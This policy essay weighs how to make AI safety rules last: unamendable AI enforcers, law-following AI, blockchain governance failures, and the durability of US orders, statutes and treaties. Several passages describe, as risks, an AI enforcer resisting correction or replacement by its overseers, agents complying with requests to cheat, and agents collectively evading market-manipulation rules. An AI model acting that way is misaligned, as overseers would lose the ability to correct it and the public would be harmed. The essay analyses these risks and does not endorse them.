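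They also don't argue that building one would generally be good. They think some kinds of lock-in would be catastrophes, but that it might be good to make basic human rights permanent, or to protect an institution against every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Even an institution that nobody could overthrow might let people vote to change it.

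### The case for an incorruptible enforcer

Human councils eventually fail, even if they are unlikely to fail in any one year. In the nine-member voting model with occasional lobbying, even a council that requires unanimity has about a 98 per cent chance of voting to loosen the rules in a harmful way within 300 years. If one such vote could lead to extinction, no voting threshold is strict enough for a period that long.

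An AI enforcer has no career, so a company cannot influence it with the prospect of a well-paid job. It doesn't die or retire, so a government cannot wait for a vacancy and appoint somebody more compliant. It also doesn't tire during the long quiet periods when human inspectors might stop checking carefully.

AI enforcement could also make treaties between great powers more credible. No court could make the United States and China keep to a treaty. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how two countries could enforce a treaty without a court. They would build all their military and law-enforcement AI systems to obey the treaty, and each would verify that the other had done so. Neither government could then break the treaty by giving its forces an order, and developers could not count on a later exemption.

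Some permanent rules might even preserve future choices. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from ever locking in bad values. For example, a permanent ban on using AI to seize control of a country would restrict would-be dictators but preserve many more choices for everyone else.

### Errors that nobody could correct

Copying a rule perfectly also preserves its mistakes. In the earlier example of an AI law entrenched after one year, an AI enforcer would apply all 14 hidden mistakes indefinitely, however obvious they later became.

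The voting model gives a rough idea of how good the original rule would have to be. With lobbying included, a council with a one-way change rule spends about 5 per cent of its years under a harmfully loosened rule. A permanent rule with a serious flaw is flawed every year. By this measure, AI enforcement does worse than the council if the chance of a serious flaw in the rule or its enforcer is above about 5 per cent. This comparison favours the council because it omits the years the council spends waiting for needed corrections, but few people drafting a first AI treaty could be 95 per cent sure that it had no serious flaw.

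A permanent rule also imposes its designers' values on everyone born later and leaves them less able to act on any better moral understanding they reach. Madison's argument that later generations tacitly consent to the laws they leave in place would not apply, because nobody could revoke the rule.

The AI system that enforces the rule might also be misaligned. If it can stop governments from changing the rule, it can also stop them from replacing the system after they discover that it misunderstands the rule. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution would face a relatively easy version of the alignment problem, because it would need AI only about as capable as a human and, with no competitors, could spend as long as it liked on testing. This reply is reasonable for a patient world government, but much less so for rival governments that adopt AI enforcement in a hurry after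 an accident. Before giving an AI system permanent military superiority, governments would need much stronger evidence of its alignment than METR found in Anthropic's risk report.

Permanence also makes influence over the final draft more valuable. Suppose a loophole is worth $2 billion a year to one developer. If legislators will probably close it after five years, it is worth less than $10 billion. If nobody can ever close it, it is worth about $40 billion to a company that discounts future profits at 5 per cent a year. Lobbyists would therefore have far more reason to influence the last revision than any ordinary one. A government might go further and write a rule that keeps it in power permanently.

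MacAskill considers such outcomes among the most important things that people can influence this century. In the past, death, foreign rivals and disruptive inventions prevented any set of values from lasting indefinitely, but advanced technology could remove all three obstacles. He expects the variance in how good the long-term future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. A global dictatorship would be especially dangerous because the people most likely to win such power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

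People might also reach this point without deciding to make anything permanent. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers use a short period of secure power to arrange a longer one. Suppose a world government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first 10 years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the 40 after that, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is then about 81 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that such gradual stabilisation lets people reflect for centuries before settling on their values. But people get that advantage only if the public, rather than the rulers, decides on each extension, and an emergency AI safety regime would need the same safeguard.

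### Three strengths of AI enforcement

In the strongest version of AI enforcement, nobody can change the content of a rule, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule would work like an unamendable constitutional clause, except that no court or army could set it aside.

In a weaker version, the AI system protects only the amendment procedure. People could adopt any limit through the agreed vote, but the system would block a change that bypassed it. Finnveden and colleagues think a similar institution might be good, one that resists every source of change except those that people endorse.

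The weakest version obeys whatever law is validly in force. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI agents, which are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. *Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to agents that governments deploy under a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would check its plan against the treaty's text and, if necessary, a tribunal's rulings, and would refuse to act if a breach was too likely. Governments might then need fewer intrusive inspections to trust each other.

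One argument for this version is that governments that replace human officials with AI that isn't law-following could lose a safeguard they have always relied on. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they worry about prosecution. An AI agent that aims only to please its principal, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", would do none of these things. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

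AI systems do not yet reason about law reliably enough to enforce rules that no human can amend. In a 2025 competition for law students, judges gave AI-written submissions average to superior marks but found their legal analysis weak. An AI system's explanation for a legal conclusion may also differ from how it reached that conclusion. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that engineers cannot simply program an AI system to obey the law, because its behaviour comes from training rather than fixed rules.

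Existing law may also be the wrong standard for AI systems to follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. For example, many AI agents together might learn to get around rules against market manipulation. Legislators would have to change the law as they discovered such problems, so law-following AI makes an easy amendment procedure more valuable. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a warning that an AI system told to maximise profit legally might find loopholes that humans cannot understand. It also predicts that AI systems will help produce legal doctrine, in which case they would partly write the law they obey.

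### One disputed amendment

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its 15-member council can change the limit with ten votes. The council votes ten to five to raise the limit tenfold for medical models. One of the ten votes came from the delegate of a general who had overthrown his country's government a week earlier. The ousted president opposes the change and still claims to speak for the country. If that claim is valid, the amendment has only nine votes and fails.

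An AI system that enforces fixed rules would ignore the vote even if all 15 members agreed, so the medical models would stay blocked. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the limit would also become about 59,000 times looser in effect within ten years, and nobody could lower it. The designers could instead tell the AI system to prevent catastrophes and adjust the limit as needed, but then the AI system would hold the amendment power.

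An AI system that guards only the procedure would accept any limit with ten valid votes, however dangerous. To determine which votes were valid, it would have to decide questions such as who represents a country after a coup. Governments often disagree about such questions. They can appeal or defy a human court's ruling, but they could do neither with the AI system's decision, so the system would have great political power when people disagreed most. Its designers could tell it to defer to a human court, but anyone who wanted to loosen the limit would then try to influence the choice of judges.

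Treaty-following agents would each obey the version of the treaty that applied to their own country. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that they could handle amendments that bind only some members, if each agent knows which version applies. In this case the dispute is over which version applies, so agents in some countries might allow the medical training while agents in others refused. A human tribunal could settle the dispute, and the agents would follow its ruling.

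| | Fixed content | Amendment procedure only | Whatever law is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a 15–0 vote to raise the limit | None | The limit rises | The limit rises |
| Who settles the disputed vote | Nobody needs to | The AI system | A human tribunal |
| Protection against a valid but harmful vote | Complete, while the enforcer works as intended | None | None |
| How people correct a mistaken limit | They cannot | Ten valid votes | Ten valid votes |
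| How people correct a faulty AI system | They cannot | They cannot | They retrain or replace it |

Law-following AI prevents cheating but does not stop the parties from lawfully weakening the treaty. It could even make capture worse, because a company that won control of the legislature would get perfect obedience to the laws it wanted, with no officials delaying enforcement. But governments could try law-following AI and then abandon it, which makes it a much safer place to start than either of the versions that no human could reverse.

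### The DAO and Beanstalk

People have already tried enforcing rules with software on a small scale, using blockchains, which are records that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs that hold and move money. In spring 2016, investors put about 12 million ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $150 million, into a program called The DAO, which would invest the money according to their votes. Under The DAO's published terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

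The code mistakenly paid out a withdrawal before updating the investor's balance, so another program could withdraw the same money repeatedly. On 17 June somebody used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total. It was worth roughly $50 million to $70 million, depending on whether it is valued at the price before or after the news broke. An anonymous letter, which may not have come from the thief, argued that the withdrawals were legitimate because the code allowed them.

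Fortunately for the investors, the code also kept the thief from spending the ether for several weeks. In a non-binding poll weighted by ether holdings, 87 per cent of the vote was for reversing the theft, though only about 5.5 per cent of all ether was voted. On 20 July most of the people running Ethereum's computers switched to new software that let the investors reclaim their money. A minority kept the original record going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

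The DAO's code was therefore unchangeable only while people chose to run it. That choice let them correct an otherwise permanent error, but it also let them rewrite a supposedly permanent record after a poll in which less than 5 per cent of all ether had backed the change. An AI regime with fixed rules would remove that choice. The people who disagreed about The DAO could also split into separate networks, but a worldwide limit on dangerous AI would not work if people could leave it.

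Beanstalk, another program on Ethereum, failed although its software followed the amendment rule exactly. It issued a currency meant to stay worth one dollar and gave votes to people who deposited money. Under an emergency rule, a two-thirds majority could enact a proposal after 24 hours. In April 2022 an attacker proposed sending Beanstalk's reserves to an account the attacker controlled. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction.

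The attacker deposited the borrowed money and gained more than two thirds of the votes. The proposal passed, the reserves were transferred, and the attacker repaid the loans, all in one transaction. At the main lender's standard fee of 0.09 per cent, borrowing $1 billion cost about $900,000. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, but the attacker kept only about $76 million. Most of the difference was the face value of Beanstalk's own currency, which collapsed.

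Beanstalk's 24-hour delay applied to the proposal but not to the votes, so nobody could see the majority forming. A rule that counted only money deposited before the proposal would have stopped this attack. When the developers relaunched Beanstalk in August 2022, they put a group of human keyholders in charge of carrying out the results of votes.

Unlike Beanstalk's simple code, an AI system that understood the purpose of the amendment rule might have recognised the attack. This is an advantage of AI enforcement over ordinary software. But to stop the theft, the AI system would have had to reject a majority that met every written requirement. A system with that power could also reject a majority of voters whose motives it had misjudged.

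### The November 2026 dispute

AI leaders have recently argued in public about the broader question of whether people should ever hand important decisions to AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people share this view because they have "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good, and he urged the audience to reject the consensus (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

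*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a consensus among some Anthropic employees, reported by the news site Axios on 25 November, that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, keeping people in charge becomes irrational or even unethical.

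Rival executives had already objected to such ideas. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios stood by its report, which had cited a February interview in which Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The report also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge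 even if they made worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

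None of these executives called for AI enforcement that people could never change. The adjustable limits that Altman proposed five days later also let people revise the rules. The executives disagreed less about the principle than about how much work to automate and whose products matched what they said.

Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing is useful, but AI enforcement can involve either. An AI system is completing a task when it detects an illegal training run and reports it to a human regulator, but it is governing if it decides whether an amendment is valid and can stop a government that disagrees.

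Anthropic also told Axios that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. This makes a model easier to correct if it turns out to be misaligned. Such a model could help people enforce current law, but it could not enforce an unamendable rule, because that would require resisting the people who oversee it.

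## Which legal forms last: executive orders, statutes and treaties

Safety rules do not yet have an enforcer that no government can overrule, so for now their survival depends partly on their legal form. In the United States, statutes are generally hard both to adopt and to undo. Treaties are hard to adopt but usually easier to undo, because a president needs the votes of 67 senators to join one but can usually leave it without asking any of them. The usual advice is to pick the strongest form within reach, which means a statute rather than an executive order, and a treaty where other countries matter. That advice is less reliable for treaties because it assumes that whatever is hard to adopt is also hard to undo.

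### Executive orders

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the federal government. The president can issue or cancel one with a single signature. An order can use only powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, so it can't set up a licensing system for AI developers unless Congress has authorized one.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, drew part of its authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancels 78 presidential actions in a single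 list, including the AI order as item (ggg).

Revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it, so Trump told two advisers to review those actions and reverse them where appropriate. Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to clear away AI policies he considered obstacles to innovation. Congress did not vote on any of this. It received formal notice of the revocation eight weeks afterwards, in a letter reproduced in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

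Most orders last far longer. *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee, Good Authority, 2017) counted 4,244 orders from Harry Truman to Barack Obama, of which later presidents reversed 508, or 12 per cent. Only 5 per cent of the reversals came in a new president's first 30 days, and no president reversed more than eight orders in that time. In a longer count of nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021, about 26 per cent were ever revoked, and the chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was 11 per cent. If that chance were the same in every term, 44 per cent of orders would be revoked within five terms. The actual share is lower, so the risk seems to fall as orders age.

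These averages probably make an AI safety order look more durable than it is, because they include thousands of routine orders, while contested ones can change whenever the presidency changes party. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* cites a 1992 order that made federal contractors tell employees they did not have to join a union. Presidents reversed the policy in 1993, 2001 and 2009.

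Reversals have also become much faster. Trump's list of 78 actions included 67 executive orders, 41 per cent of all the orders Biden had signed. George W. Bush, who held the record in Pfiffner and Lee's count, reversed 64 orders in eight years.

Researchers disagree about how much a change of party matters. Pfiffner and Lee found almost as many reversals when the presidency stayed with the same party as when it changed parties. Thrower (2017), in *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, found that an order's survival depends on the later political climate. An extension of those data to 2021 suggests that revocation in the next term is about 4.5 percentage points more likely if the next president comes from the other party, a large effect compared with the 11 per cent average. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that a raw count includes many administrative orders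 that neither party cares about.

How long an order lasts also depends on what it does. Presidents have revoked 21 per cent of the orders that moved, sold or earmarked government property or staff, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Revoking an order doesn't bring back land that the government has sold. An order to build a secure government centre for testing AI models would leave behind a building and trained staff if it were revoked. A reporting duty leaves very little once companies stop reporting, and reporting was most of what Order 14110 required of developers.

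### The AI inventories that survived

Federal agencies' duty to list the ways they use AI has lasted through two changes of party in the White House. Trump ordered the lists in December 2020, and Biden kept the requirement. In 2024 Biden's administration also required agencies to tell people when AI was involved in a decision, let them opt out, and give them human review and an appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the Trump administration's replacement memorandum of April 2025 kept the inventories, appeals and human oversight but dropped the notice and opt-out duties. Agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, about twice the 1,757 of the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

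Legal form may explain part of this. Congress put the inventory duty into a statute in December 2022, and *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), cites that statute alongside the 2020 order and the 2025 memorandum. But the appeals also survived, without a comparable statute to support them. Trump had also created the inventories himself, and they imposed no burden on AI developers. Governments often keep duties they don't mind, so this is weak evidence about whether a limit that large companies want removed would last.

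A duty can also remain in law while agencies carry it out poorly. GAO, Congress's audit office, found incomplete entries in the 2022 inventories. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

The statute's inventory requirement also expires. Under *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* in the U.S. Code, it lasts five years from a start no later than February 2023, so it should lapse by about February 2028. Unless Congress renews it, a president could then end the inventories by executive order.

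### Statutes

Repealing a federal statute normally takes a majority in the House, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, and some tax and spending bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Defenders of a law can therefore stop a repeal at any one of several stages.

Anyone passing a new law faces the same obstacles, but Ragusa argues in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeal is harder still. Sponsors of a new bill can win votes by changing what is in it. With a repeal, legislators can choose only between the current law and whatever applied before, so sponsors have little to trade. An existing law also has beneficiaries who will fight for it, and the party that passed it wants to protect its record. Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types and found that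 repeals were the least likely to become law, even after accounting for other differences between the bills.

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) studied major repeals over more than 130 years and found that they rise sharply when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. The Republicans who took Congress in the 1994 elections met both conditions, and over the next few years Congress repealed the national speed limit, the main federal welfare programme and the Glass-Steagall restrictions on banks. One-party control of both Congress and the presidency by itself only weakly predicts repeals.

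Most repeals come within ten years of a law's passage, and the probability of repeal drops sharply after that. An AI safety law would be most at risk of repeal in the same decade it most needed correcting. Its supporters might then hesitate to propose even useful amendments, for fear of what opponents would add.

Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective. If that finding is right, mistakes written into statutes last about as long as good rules.

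After the 2024 elections, Ragusa also predicted that Congress would leave two of Biden's main economic laws largely intact: the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy. The CHIPS Act survived, and a July 2025 bill raised a related tax credit. The same bill did not repeal the Inflation Reduction Act, but it ended or shortened many of the clean-energy credits that were the law's main purpose. Similarly, in 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, then cut its penalty for being uninsured to $0. Studies that track only repeals would count all three laws as having survived.

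*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) counts amendments instead, including those that strengthen a law. It finds that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. This is some evidence against the common view that a safety law needs support from both parties to last. But a compromise may leave more for later legislators to finish, and some of their changes may improve the law. Executive orders show the opposite pattern, with presidents more often revoking orders issued when one party controlled the whole government. A united majority can write a statute tightly and then use Congress's many obstacles to defend it, but no such obstacles protect an order from the next president.

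A stronger legal form does not guarantee that a law will survive intense opposition. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three major campaigns since 1900 to repeal domestic measures that Congress had passed. They targeted Prohibition (the ban on alcohol), the Affordable Care Act, and a clause of the 1947 Taft–Hartley Act that lets states restrict union membership rules. Prohibition was in the Constitution, which takes two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states to amend, yet the country repealed it after 14 years. The other two were ordinary statutes and are still law, although the Democratic platform attacked Taft–Hartley nine times between 1948 and 1980. Three extreme cases can't establish a rule, but they are evidence against ranking laws' durability only by how hard they are to amend.

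The agencies that apply statutes are often not permanent. By the political scientist David Lewis's count, about three in five of the federal agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997. *Political Learning from Rare Events* tests the old belief that agencies become safer with age and finds that, in these data, the risk of closure does not simply fall as they get older. It proposes that politicians close an agency only after learning enough about it. If so, a new AI regulator might be fairly safe at first and then face a period of greater risk.

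### Weakening a statute without repealing it

A president can withhold money from a programme that Congress has funded. A 1974 law lets the president ask Congress to cancel spending and hold the money back for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If the request comes late enough in the financial year, the money expires before the 45 days are over. Trump tried this in August 2025 with $4.9 billion of foreign aid, and in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit continued. A safety agency that depended on yearly funding could lose much of its budget this way, even if its statute stayed in force. Fees from developers would protect it better, but would make it depend on the companies it regulates.

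Officials can also waive a rule case by case. The budget office's guidance lets the chief AI officer of each federal agency waive required safeguards for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that they would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies must report each waiver within 30 days and publish summaries. These disclosures make abuse easier to spot, but the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it.

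Regulations that agencies write under a statute are easier to remove than the statute itself. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets a new Congress and president cancel rules from roughly the last months of the previous administration, with only a simple majority in the Senate. Afterwards, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorises it. *Half of 2025's public laws are Biden rule killers*, from CEI, a think tank that favours deregulation, counts 16 such cancellations among the first 31 laws of the Congress that began in January 2025. Congress had used the procedure successfully only once before Trump's first term.

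The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes the procedure, calculated that the successful resolutions spent an average of 82 days in Congress, while the rules they cancelled had taken an average of 1,411 days to develop. An agency that took that long to write an AI safety rule and finished it late in an election year could lose the rule by the following summer.

### Federal override of state AI laws

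Congress can also override state AI laws, because a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it. States had passed 131 AI laws by 2024, up from one in 2016, according to Gaikwad and colleagues. One act of Congress could disable many of them at once. Congress could also override the privacy law that California's voters passed in 2020, even though those voters can stop their own legislature from weakening it.

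Congress has not barred states from regulating AI so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to make some broadband funding depend on states' AI policies.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC has since contested every federal move of this kind. EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. An agency can sometimes override a state law, but only with authority from Congress. Lawsuits and lost funding can still make a state reluctant to pass or enforce a valid law.

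On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that combined new federal duties with a three-year override of state laws. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) described it as an attempt to put existing federal programmes into statute as well. The override would have covered state laws on AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and in exchange the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

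Six months later the main proposals had moved in the opposite direction. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a federal regulator without overriding stronger state laws. None had become law by 4 December.

A federal law of this type sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, so a developer that wanted weaker rules in California would have to persuade California's legislature as well as Congress. But a later majority in Congress could use ordinary legislation, perhaps a clause in a budget bill, to bar states from setting stricter rules.

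### The bill that never passed

Survival figures for statutes leave out the bills that never pass. For example, Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament's session ended, which killed all unfinished government bills.

An adviser who recommends the strongest form should therefore discount it by the chance that it never passes. A bill that has a one-in-four chance of passing, and would be expected to last 20 years if it did, provides five years of protection on average. An order that is certain to take effect and lasts four years provides nearly as much, and sooner. A government can try both, as with the AI inventories, by issuing an order first and asking Congress to enact its contents later. Statutes also change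 after they pass, as the EU and Colorado AI laws did in 2026.

### Leaving a treaty

Amending a treaty takes the agreement of other governments, often all of them. Leaving usually takes one letter and some waiting, so a government that cannot get a limit loosened can simply go. Four well-known cases are:

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972, on US and Soviet missile defences | 6 months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
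| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987, on US and Soviet ground-launched missiles | 6 months | The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August |
| Paris Agreement, 2015, on climate change | 1 year, after at least 3 years of membership | The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and other governments dispute its validity |

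Withdrawal from treaties is uncommon overall. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, and many of those agreements had dozens of parties. But a treaty that restrains powerful countries from building something they want is more like the ABM and INF treaties than an agreement on postal services or customs forms.

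How much one country's withdrawal from a treaty matters depends on who else belongs. The ABM and INF treaties effectively had two sides, so the American exit ended them. The Paris Agreement carried on with nearly 200 parties after the United States left. An AI agreement that depended on the United States and China would also end if either withdrew, however many smaller countries had signed it.

Other governments can penalize a country for leaving a treaty. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear warheads. The United States later justified leaving the INF Treaty by accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. Leaving damages a government's reputation less when it can make a plausible accusation like this, and accusations of secret AI training would be very hard to disprove.

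Longer notice periods can give voters a chance to intervene. Trump announced the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement's three-year bar on giving notice and its one-year notice period delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden won and rejoined, so the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the three-year bar had already passed, so leaving took a year. If an AI treaty required more than four years' notice, every American withdrawal would have to wait for a presidential election. But a government can stop cooperating long before its withdrawal takes effect, and Trump said in 2017 that his would.

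Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI agreement, which he notes is near the short end of the 86 agreements in an earlier study, at the 28th percentile. He also notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no exit clause normally cannot withdraw on its own unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A party can also invoke an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks these conditions might be met if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

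Leaving out the exit clause would therefore give an AI treaty more legal protection than a long notice period, but it might keep governments from joining. North Korea's exit from the NPT shows the limits of legal protection. The country announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the announcement one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The legal dispute did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

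### Who can withdraw the United States

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, but sets out no procedure for ending them. In 1979 Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's approval. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right, and presidents have since treated withdrawal as their own decision. George W. Bush withdrew the US from the ABM Treaty on that basis, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by 32 House members challenging the withdrawal.

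Congress has tried to take back some of the power to withdraw from treaties. A law passed in December 2023 bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested it. In an earlier attempt, in 2019, Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without the warning, and the Justice Department's lawyers then declared the requirement unconstitutional.

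Presidents can also join some agreements without the Senate, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement. These are easy to enter, leave and rejoin. A treaty that needs Senate approval is hard to enter but easy to leave, and rejoining it might take 67 Senate votes again. If the next government may oppose a rule, putting it in such a treaty can therefore make withdrawal harder to reverse without making it less likely.

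The Senate's role is more useful if Congress also passes a statute that puts the treaty's limits into domestic law. If the president then withdrew from the treaty, the statute would remain in force, and American companies would still have to obey a limit on training computation until Congress voted to remove it. Some other countries restrict withdrawal itself. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could begin leaving the European Union.

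### Speed and control compared

| Form | Time to adopt | Time to undo | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Days to months | One day | The president |
| Federal regulation | Often several years | About 12 weeks if it is recent, otherwise often years | Congress with the president, or the agency |
| Federal statute | Months to years, if it passes | Months to years, and repeal is rare after the first decade | The House, normally 60 senators, and the president |
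| State statute | About nine months for SB 53 | Months | The state legislature and governor, or Congress |
| Treaty with Senate approval | About three years for the ABM Treaty and over six for INF, from first talks to taking effect | Six months in both cases | In practice, the president |
| Agreement without Senate approval | Nine months for the United States to join Paris after its adoption | One year | The president |

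Of these legal forms, statutes have the strongest formal protection. A company's own safety framework would have the weakest, because its board can rewrite it. The forms' survival records are hard to compare because researchers count different events: revocations for orders, repeals or amendments for statutes, closures for agencies and withdrawals for treaties. Politicians also choose which form to use, and a president often issues an order because Congress refused to pass a bill. Such a policy was already contested and might have been short-lived as a statute too.

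A fairer test would follow similar duties in different legal forms through the same change of government. Researchers could take individual provisions from many executive orders and compare those that Congress also enacted with those it nearly enacted. They would have to record whether anyone still obeyed and enforced each duty, since a count of deleted texts would miss changes such as cutting the insurance penalty to $0. If the enacted provisions kept working much more often, legal form would explain most of the difference. If both groups did about equally well, drafters should focus less on legal form and more on who will defend the rule.

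The AI inventories will be a small test of this kind in 2028 if Congress lets the statutory duty lapse, because agencies would then list their AI systems only if the president still wanted them to.

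## Does revision favour the regulated industry

The case for entrenchment is much stronger if officials' revisions to rules tend to favour the companies bound by them. The evidence includes several AI rules that lawmakers and companies had revised by late 2026, as well as older regimes.

### How an industry wins a revision

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that politicians supply regulation to industries in exchange for votes and campaign money. An industry may want a subsidy, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitutes for its product, or fixed prices. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher in states where farmers had more trucks, and in states where railways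 mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks could not yet compete.

The truckers were the regulated industry, but in many states the railways got the rule they wanted. Capture can therefore make rules stricter, and counting only loosened rules would miss such cases.

Regulated companies should find revisions easier to win than the original vote. Legislators usually pass a safety law after an accident or scandal, and few people are still watching two years later. The questions have also become more technical, and while voters can follow an argument about whether to regulate AI in hiring, hardly anyone follows one about the definition of a "safety component". Companies that once guessed at their costs now have compliance departments that can estimate what every clause costs them. The people the rule protects rarely know it, because nobody can identify the accidents it prevented.

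The same experience teaches officials which clauses do no good, and companies lobby against useless duties as well as useful ones. Suppose companies lobby for 90 per cent of the relaxations that would serve the public and 99 per cent of those that would harm it. If someone thought a relaxation was equally likely to serve or harm the public, learning that companies had lobbied for it should raise their estimate of the chance of harm from 50 per cent to only 52 per cent.

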